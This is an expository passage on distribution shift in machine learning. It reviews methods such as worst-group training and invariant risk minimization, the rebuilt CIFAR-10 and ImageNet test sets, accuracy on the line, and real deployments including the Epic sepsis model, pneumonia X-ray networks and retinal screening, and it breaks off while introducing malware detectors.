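Worst-group training doesn't require knowing how common each group will be in deployment. The engineer sorts the training examples into groups, and the algorithm gives each group a weight. After every batch, it raises the weights of groups with high error, then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted error. This continues until no group's error is much higher than it has to be.

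Both methods work poorly when a network can memorize its training set, because once the error on every training example is zero, multiplying it by 21 changes nothing. In CelebA, worst-group training alone gave 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues then made memorization harder by penalizing large weights in the network. With the penalty, worst-group training reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

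They also compared all three methods after tuning each one. The table gives accuracy in the worst group. For importance weighting, they drew training examples from every group equally often.

| Data | Ordinary training | Importance weighting | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity photographs | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

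Worst-group training lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If deployment has the same mix of groups as training, ordinary training is therefore the better choice for someone who cares only about average accuracy.

These gains depend on people knowing which groups to protect, though the groups need not be exact. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex in CelebA with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant features, accuracy in the worst of the original groups was still 78.9%. But for the bird experiment, they tuned their settings on a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water, and they acknowledge that tuning would be harder on a set as skewed as the training data.

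Some newer methods are said to work without group labels, but *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) points out that all of those in its comparison still use group information to select the final model. Methods that protect a group may also fail if the group changes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method's accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the researchers changed the make-up of the minority group.

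### Learning features that stay stable

The engineer may not know which feature is the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed finding it by comparing training sets from different sources, which they call environments. In Colored MNIST, the color matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so color deserves more confidence in the second. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both. Their method, invariant risk minimization, looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

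Checking this exactly is difficult, so in practice the algorithm minimizes the sum, over all environments e, of

R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(wΦ) at w = 1)²

Φ is the network's output and R_e is its error in environment e. Multiplying the output by a number w slightly above 1 makes all the predictions more confident. If this would change the error in some environment, the slope of R_e with respect to w is not zero there, and the network receives a penalty. The engineer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. A network that relied on color would tend to be overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so it would receive a penalty in both.

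On Colored MNIST, this method was right 70.8% of the time in training and 66.9% on the reversed colors, where ordinary training was right 17.1% of the time. The method works here only because color matches the label at different rates in the two training environments. If color had matched the label 85% of the time in both, it would have looked as stable as shape. Shuffling the two training sets together would also hide the difference, because the record of which set each example came from would be lost. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the stable features the method finds carry over to new environments, but the number of training environments required grows with the number of inputs. In this experiment, two were enough.

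### How hard ordinary training is to beat

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, which means training on several sources and predicting on an unseen one, but they had tested these methods under inconsistent conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, with seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons or different camera locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, holding out one domain at a time for testing. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

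The result depended on how the researchers chose each method's settings. The table gives average accuracy when they chose the settings using data from the training domains and when they used labeled data from the test domain instead.

| Method | Colored MNIST, training domains | Colored MNIST, test domain | All seven, training domains | All seven, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
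| Invariant risk minimization | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Worst-group training | 52.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 68.4% |

Invariant learning loses its advantage on Colored MNIST when the engineer chooses settings on the training domains. Color predicts the label better than shape does in those domains, so the engineer will discard any version of the model that ignores color. Choosing settings on the test domain avoids this but requires labels from where the model will be used, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

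An average over held-out domains can also hide a failure on one of them. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists 14 methods that averaged between 52.7% and 54.9% on Colored MNIST. On the domain with reversed colors, their accuracy was between 20.3% and 27.6%, while the paper's own method reached 59.9%.

DomainBed's results are consistent with the gains on the bird photographs because the two experiments used different groups. Sagawa and colleagues marked for the algorithm which images went against the shortcut, while DomainBed used the training domains as groups, and a good result on the worst training domain may not carry over to a new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that every method relies on some kind of stability across domains that nobody can test in advance. They attribute the strength of ordinary training partly to a larger network, careful tuning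 and data augmentation (adding randomly cropped, flipped or recolored copies of the training images).

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm the finding. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) retested a method whose published accuracy on wildlife photographs from new camera locations was 56.4%, about ten points above DomainBed's figure for ordinary training. In the retest, the method scored 50.3% and ordinary training scored 49.0%. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested models that recognize people's activities from phone sensors, and found no alternative training objective that was significantly better overall than ordinary training. The best was ahead by 0.8 points, which could be chance.

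The largest recent comparison is less clear-cut. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained directly on the new domain.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the new domain |
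|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which fits the sentiment task but understates the gains of five points on kitchen actions and eight on motor faults. It is hard to know which method to pick, because the best one on kitchen actions came last on motor faults, below ordinary training. Training on data from the new domain beat every method on all three tasks.

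*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the right answer for the same input differs between domains, a model with information about the domain can do strictly better than one trained on pooled data without it. For example, if radiologists at two hospitals label faint shadows differently, a pooled model has to give both hospitals the same answer, while a model that also receives the hospital as an input can give each its own.

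## Rebuilt test sets and naturally occurring shifts

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses to unintended changes in the data by rebuilding a well-known test set, following the original instructions as closely as they can, and scoring existing models on the new images. If nothing has changed, the old and new scores should agree to within sampling error.

### CIFAR-10, collected twice

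CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny color images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Its makers paid students to pick out suitable images from Tiny Images, an archive of 80 million pictures sorted under about 75,000 keywords. By 2018, researchers had been comparing models on the same 10,000 test images for almost ten years, so CIFAR-10 was a good place to check whether heavy reuse had made test results less reliable.

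Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set for CIFAR-10. They traced every original image back to its keyword and took new images from the most common keywords in matching proportions. Matching the keywords kept the task similar. The most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber", for example, so a test set of airliners would have been a different task. One researcher acted as the original student labelers and chose about 9,000 candidates, and another acted as the original research team and removed unclear ones. They also removed near-copies of the old images and ran no model on the new images until the set was complete. The set, now known as CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

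All 30 models were less accurate on the rebuilt test set. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 85% for standard networks and from 97.1% to 93.0% for the best model, while one of the weakest models lost 15 percentage points. The researchers then tested several explanations for the drop.

| Possible cause | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Margin of error for 2,000 images | About 1.2 points |
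| Near-copies of training images in the old test set | Found about 800 | Explains at most 1 point |
| Settings tuned to the old test set | Retuned one network on the new images | 85.3% became 85.8% |
| The new images are of a different kind | Added half of them to the training set | 84.9% became 85.1% and 85.4% in two trials |
| A lucky split of the old data | Reshuffled the old training and test images | Scores stayed close to the old ones |

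None of these explains an eight-point difference. The fourth check is weak because it added only 1,010 images to a training set of 50,000. The last check could not have detected a shift, just as reshuffling the hospital's scans could not.

### ImageNet and the case against overuse

A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet's makers had collected photographs from Flickr and other sites and shown them to paid online workers, who ticked the images that matched a class such as "throne". The share of workers who tick an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues showed each new candidate to at least ten workers. To build ImageNetV2, they chose ten images per class, 10,000 in total, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

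| Test set | Model | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Accuracy fell on the new test sets, but the ranking of the models barely changed. This is the main evidence that overuse of the old test sets did not cause the drop. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test images, later models would have been tuned the most, and their gains on the old images would have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. Instead, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set came with an average of 1.11 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10.

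Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument: the ranking and the gains would look the same if overuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. They consider it more likely that the new images are slightly harder, and they had evidence that small changes in how images are collected matter a great deal. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, again with correct labels. When they kept only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set, compared with 11.8 points lower for ImageNetV2. When they kept the images that workers selected most often, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original.

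### A bias in the replication

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matching made ImageNetV2 too hard. Ten workers' judgments give only a rough estimate of how clear an image is, and images with the same estimate can differ in average clarity from one collection to another.

Suppose each worker has a 90% chance of selecting a clear image and a 60% chance of selecting an unclear one. Suppose also that 80% of ImageNet's images are clear, but only 30% of the unfiltered Flickr images. Among images that exactly eight of ten workers selected, Bayes' rule implies that about 87% of those from ImageNet are clear, but only about 41% of those from Flickr, because many of the Flickr images are unclear ones that happened to be selected by more workers than expected. Matching the two groups by their measured selection rates therefore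 fills the new test set with harder images, even though no single measurement is biased.

To check this, Engstrom and colleagues collected new readings from 40 workers per image. ImageNetV2's average selection frequency was slightly higher than ImageNet's in the original readings (73% against 71%) but lower in the new ones (80.7% against 85.2%). They then estimated how much accuracy would have dropped if the true selection frequencies had matched.

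| Method | Average drop |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the new images using the 40-worker readings | 5.7 points |
| Also correct for the remaining noise, by recomputing with one worker left out at a time | 4.6 points |
| Model the noise explicitly | 3.6 points, give or take 1.5 |

About 70% of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 comes from the new images being less clear than intended. The models did make those extra errors on ImageNetV2, but its images were not equivalent to the old ones.

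The remaining 3.6 points have several possible causes. The correction ignores that some workers are stricter than others. Standards may also have changed between the two collections, in which case the old images have passed two different filters and the new ones only one. Real distribution shift and overuse are possible too, and the correction weakens the evidence against overuse. After the correction, each point gained on the old images goes with 1.01 points on the new ones, give or take 0.09. There is still no sign that gains shrink on the new images, but later models no longer clearly gain more on them than on the old ones.

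This objection doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because there the researchers matched keywords, which they could read exactly. People also don't seem to find the new CIFAR-10 images harder. In a small test by Recht and colleagues, human accuracy was about the same on the old images and on the new images that models misclassified most often.

### Accuracy on the line

The stable ranking turned out to be common. *Accuracy on the Line* compared how more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large networks, scored on familiar and shifted data. Plotted against each other, the two sets of scores usually fell close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10 and a second rebuilt version of it, the line accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the new scores. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data from the same source changed its scores but kept it on the same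 line.

The line is straightest after a rescaling with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each model has a skill s and classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over all the images gives

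accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives a quantity that is linear in s, so the rescaled old and new scores are also linearly related. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every model's rescaled score drops equally, but the drop in accuracy varies from model to model. The table is based on an assumed drop of 0.4 on the rescaled axis.

| Old accuracy | New accuracy | Loss |
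|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89.3% | 5.7 points |
| 80% | 67.1% | 12.9 points |
| 60% | 44.2% | 15.8 points |

In this model, the same shift costs a good model fewer points than a mediocre one, which is roughly what happened on CIFAR-10.

When the line holds, an engineer with ten candidate models and no labels from the new setting can pick the one with the best ordinary test score, which the worst-case bounds of learning theory don't guarantee. But the engineer still won't know how accurate that model will be in the new setting, because each pair of datasets has its own line. By the formulas of Recht and colleagues, a model that scores 83% on the old images would score about 68% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 72% on ImageNetV2. On the most often selected Flickr images, the average score went up. To find the line, the engineer needs labeled examples from the new setting, and those could be used to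 measure the chosen model's accuracy directly.

### Hospitals, wildlife cameras and satellites

Rebuilt test sets imitate the original data, but most deployments involve a new place or a later date. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets published in 2021, covers shifts of this kind. *Accuracy on the Line* examines three of its tasks.

| Task | What differs in the new data | Variation the line accounts for |
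|---|---|---|
| Classify satellite images | Taken in 2016–2018 instead of 2002–2013; scored on the worst region | 98% |
| Identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in new locations | 88% for networks first trained on ImageNet, 54% for others |
| Find tumors in tissue images | A hospital absent from training | No clear line |

The tumor task is the most worrying of the three. Among models that were right on 95% of images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging over ten training runs of each model. Artificially varying the training images reduced it a good deal but didn't eliminate it. An engineer who chose among these models by test score could therefore end up with one that was useless at the new hospital.

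This may be because tissue images from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a test set of thousands of images contains far fewer independent cases than images. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, making the test images more alike increased the spread much more than making the training images more alike.

Special training methods have not closed the gaps. Dong and colleagues note that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks have substantial performance losses on WILDS.

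### When better models do worse

The line can also slope downward. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this by combining wrong labels in the training data, a shortcut, and models that fit every training example exactly. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to rely on features unrelated to the right answer. This may reduce accuracy only slightly on familiar data, but the model makes many more errors when those features shift.

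Researchers trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the correct label, and corrupted each label with 50% probability. Among networks that had memorized the training set, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and the researchers stopped the networks from memorizing them. In a simulation with simple linear models and some wrong labels, enlarging the training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data.

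Few datasets have that many wrong labels. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that many benchmarks that show the line cannot test whether models rely on shortcuts. If a shortcut predicts the answer in both the old and the new data, a model that uses it will do well on both. The models' accuracies then fall on a line, and shortcuts appear harmless. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line.

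In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of the condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube. It would still score well at a second hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment, but it would fail on undiagnosed patients, who need it most. They recommend looking for test data in which an event such as a pandemic has broken the usual associations.

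A benchmark with accuracy on the line can still be used to estimate accuracy at hospitals where the tube remains informative, but it is misleading as evidence that a model would perform well without that shortcut.

A good average can also hide harm within a single test set. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system absent from training. Across models, accuracy on images like those in training had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the new images. The researchers then searched for a subset of the new images on which this relation reversed, and found one of 55,000 images with a correlation of −0.60. The benefit of choosing a better model therefore came from the other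 23% of the new images. The patients on whom better models did worse included those with disorders of the pleura, the lining of the lungs.

A search for a subset with a reversed correlation can find one by chance, so the researchers chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, which suggests that wrong labels or difficulty alone don't explain the reversal. The size of the effect varies widely. In a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the researchers found a clear reversal on only about 6% of the new images. The search also needs the right answers for the new images, so an engineer can't use it to find the badly served patients before deployment.

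### Tables of records

The image benchmarks mostly involve covariate shift, because an animal's correct label stays the same when a different camera photographs it. In records about people, the relationship between the inputs and the label can also change. Two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different incomes for reasons that no column records, and those reasons can vary by region.

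In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Jiashuo Liu and colleagues studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 combinations of models and settings. Changes in P(y|x), or concept shift, were the most common type. The team built a testbed called WhyShift that identifies the type of each shift. They warned that conclusions from benchmarks of covariate shift may not hold when P(y|x) changes. For instance, weighting old records to match the new population would not correct an income model if the same job pays less in the new region.

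### Models trained on very broad data

If accuracy drops because the data is unfamiliar, a model trained on a much wider range of images should lose less accuracy. The best-known test of this idea used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on examples of the task, by comparing each image with a written description of every class. In 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2 against the ResNet's 64.3%, and 60.2% against 25.2% on sketches of the same classes.

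Broad training doesn't always help this much. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that two CLIP models were only slightly above the usual line on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. Networks trained first on ImageNet and then on the task's data were more accurate on both old and new data than networks trained only on the task's data. For CIFAR-10 and satellite images, both kinds of network fell on the same line, but for wildlife cameras the ImageNet-trained networks followed a different one. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may prepare a network for new camera positions, whereas satellites always look straight down.

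In the same experiments, networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. The unexplained CIFAR-10 drop therefore seems to come partly from patterns that models learn from CIFAR-10's training images and partly from new test images that are harder for current methods.

Critics of the CLIP result point out that the model's training data contained a great many sketches, so sketches were familiar to it. In 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images that most resembled the test images and retrained CLIP. Its overall performance remained high, so near-copies of test images explain little of its advantage. In 2025 they removed whole styles, training only on natural photographs and testing on drawings and other renditions, and found that a significant part of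 CLIP's performance had depended on examples of the same style. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites the later result as showing that the success of large models on new domains is often an illusion, and concludes that more data alone will not solve the problem.

A model that has learned from sketches really is better at classifying them, so "illusion" is too strong a word if that is the aim. But the result limits what anyone can infer about kinds of images that the web lacks. Public test sets are a poor guide here, because their images may already be in the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues ran vision-language models, which learn from images and text as CLIP does, on the subsets that had reversed the ranking of ordinary models. The correlations were strongly positive, from 0.62 to 1.00, but they declined to call this robustness. The models might have trained on all of these public images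 or on none of them. In either case the old and new images would be equally familiar, so the comparison would not test a shift.

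## Models in use: hospital predictions and malware detection

Researchers who rebuild a test set try to keep everything the same, but a company that sells a finished model can't control the conditions in which customers use it. Hospitals have different patients, scanners and record-keeping habits, and in computer security, attackers want the model to fail.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software for hospitals, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold, staff get an alert. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

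Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives Epic's reported AUC as 0.76 to 0.83.

AUC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every threshold, the curve plots the share of sepsis patients who would trigger an alert against the share of other patients who would. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It doesn't depend on the choice of threshold or on how common sepsis is, so under pure label shift it would be the same at every hospital.

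Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63. The table shows the model's results at the hospital's own threshold, a score of 6.

| Hospitalizations | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
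| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Only 183 of the patients it detected had not received antibiotics promptly, so it rarely flagged a case that doctors had not already acted on.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria and dated the onset differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that a researcher on the study said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. This resembles concept shift, because the right answer for the same patient record can depend on which definition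 is used. The AUC could therefore have differed even if both sets of patients had been identical.

Epic told reporters that the study was hypothetical because it left out the tuning that hospitals should do before they start using the model. It also said that a threshold of 6 suited teams that wanted to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

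The AUC also depends on which of the model's scores are included. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With only the scores from before doctors had begun to act, the model did about as well as guessing.

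Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external validations of the first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

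### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a large set of decision trees instead of a weighted sum. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the new version's training labels follow Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, and that each hospital trains the model on local data. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

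In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, using the scores it produced in live use. They set each health system's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
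|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

These results match or exceed Epic's figures, except at Michigan, where the result was slightly lower. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. In the same study, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. All four sites used the same definition of sepsis and the same method, so differences in labeling rules cannot explain that range. This makes the range clearer evidence of a shift between hospitals than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's in 2021.

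The thresholds vary even more than the AUCs. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have identified fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not have predicted this from Emory's data.

The last row matters because the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored those scores and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. If we count these patients as missed, the share of sepsis cases the model caught falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, and to 54% at Emory.

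False alerts remain a burden, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally, but they cannot say how much local training contributed, because all four systems had trained the model locally before the test began. They also warn that live alerts may have made the model look more accurate by prompting doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that this effect was small.

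As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organizations still used the first.

### X-rays that reveal their hospital

The sepsis studies do not identify the features that failed to carry over. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) could look for such features more directly in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, because they trained their own networks. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital system that was not in its training data.

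The largest gap came from a network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH, so a network could do well just by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861.

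A network trained to name the source of each X-ray was right on more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Hospitals use different scanners and process their images differently, and technicians place small metal markers in the corner of the picture. A network could also tell which department of Mount Sinai an X-ray came from. Knowing the department also helps to predict pneumonia, because inpatients have it more often than emergency patients.

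The pneumonia network could have used the hospital's identity to score better on a random split of the pooled images, although this evidence doesn't prove that it did. Pooling data from several hospitals is usually a good idea, but here it created a shortcut because the hospitals differed so much in how common the disease was.

Models for COVID-19 had the same problem. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that accuracy was high on X-rays from sources seen in training and poor on X-rays from other sources. They attribute this gap to features such as the X-ray machine or the patient's position.

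### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also fail to help patients without giving a wrong answer. Google developed a network that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina about as accurately as specialists do. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020).

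The designers built the system to reject any photograph too poor to grade. Nurses often took the pictures in rooms they could not darken, and the system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images, or 21%. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist, sometimes at a distant hospital, even if the eye looked healthy to a nurse. Clinics also had to upload each image over their internet connection. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened in a day from 200 to 100.

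Declining unfamiliar inputs is a sensible response to distribution shift, but how much it limits a system's usefulness depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar, and the original test set did not contain that information. Still, when Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested the system on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening program, its diagnoses were 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease.

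### How typical these losses are

Well-known failures are not a random sample of models. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) collected studies more systematically for *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. They compared internal and external test results for the 86 algorithms that had both, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1, usually the AUC.

| Change in the external test | Algorithms | Share |
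|---|---|---|
| Any decrease | 70 | 81% |
| A decrease of at least 0.05 | 42 | 49% |
| A decrease of at least 0.10 | 21 | 24% |

The median loss was therefore a little under 0.05. Epic's first sepsis model, which lost 0.13 to 0.20 at Michigan, would fall in the worst quarter, as would Zech and colleagues' model, which lost 0.116 at Indiana. However, Epic's model is not an image model, and part of its loss came from the change of definition.

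These 86 algorithms may not represent all radiology models either. Most published algorithms at the time had no external test. Developers who expected a bad result had a reason not to run one or not to publish it, which would make the true losses larger than those in the review. But critics prefer to test models they already distrust, which would make the true losses smaller.

*Methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction models* (2025), which covers 91 studies, suggests that AUC can understate the practical loss. Some of the studies reported a utility score, which rewards early warnings, subtracts points for false alarms and missed cases, and gives 0 to a model that never raises an alert. The median score was 0.381 in internal tests and −0.164 in external ones, so by this measure the typical sepsis model was worse than no model in external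 tests.

Hospitals can test predictive models on their own patients, but many do not. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a national survey used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients.

### Accuracy over time

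A model that works at a hospital today may not work there in three years. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on a year of data from each of 32 datasets, which covered healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. They then tested the models at later dates without retraining. Accuracy declined over time for 91% of the combinations of dataset and model.

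This figure comes from models that the researchers built for the experiment and nobody had deployed, though people often repeat it as the share of AI models that get worse in use. The researchers also followed only models that predicted well soon after training. Some of those early results were luck, so the group would tend to look worse later even if the world stayed the same. The experiment also deliberately did not retrain its models, whereas many companies retrain their forecasting models regularly.

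A model's predictions can also get worse because of a change in hospital software rather than in patients. In 2008 a Boston hospital replaced the software that held its intensive-care records. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) found that the AUC of models predicting deaths there could fall by about 0.3 after the switch, because the new software stored the same measurements under different codes. Grouping the codes by clinical meaning removed most of the loss.

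A model's predictions can also get worse while its AUC stays stable. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) followed models that predicted kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals for nine years. The models continued to rank patients well but increasingly overestimated their risk. Label shift produces this pattern if the injury becomes rarer. A hospital that treated everyone above a fixed predicted risk would gradually come to treat too many people.

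The effect of time on a model's accuracy is hard to separate from other causes. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 model at a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on X-rays from a first set of patients, collected up to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set that ran to January 2022. But the second set began in March 2020, so the two periods overlapped by almost a year. The researchers also re-split the first set 200 times, because a lucky split could have raised the original AUC.

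### Malware detectors that train on the future

Malware changes quickly, but researchers have often tested malware detectors, which classify programs as malicious or harmless, on a random split of programs collected over several years. Suppose a new family of malicious apps appears in June 2016 and the collection contains 50 of them. A random 80/20 split puts about 40 in the training set and 10 in the test set, and the detector recognizes the 10 easily because it was trained on the others. A detector in use in May 2016 would have had no apps from that family to learn from.

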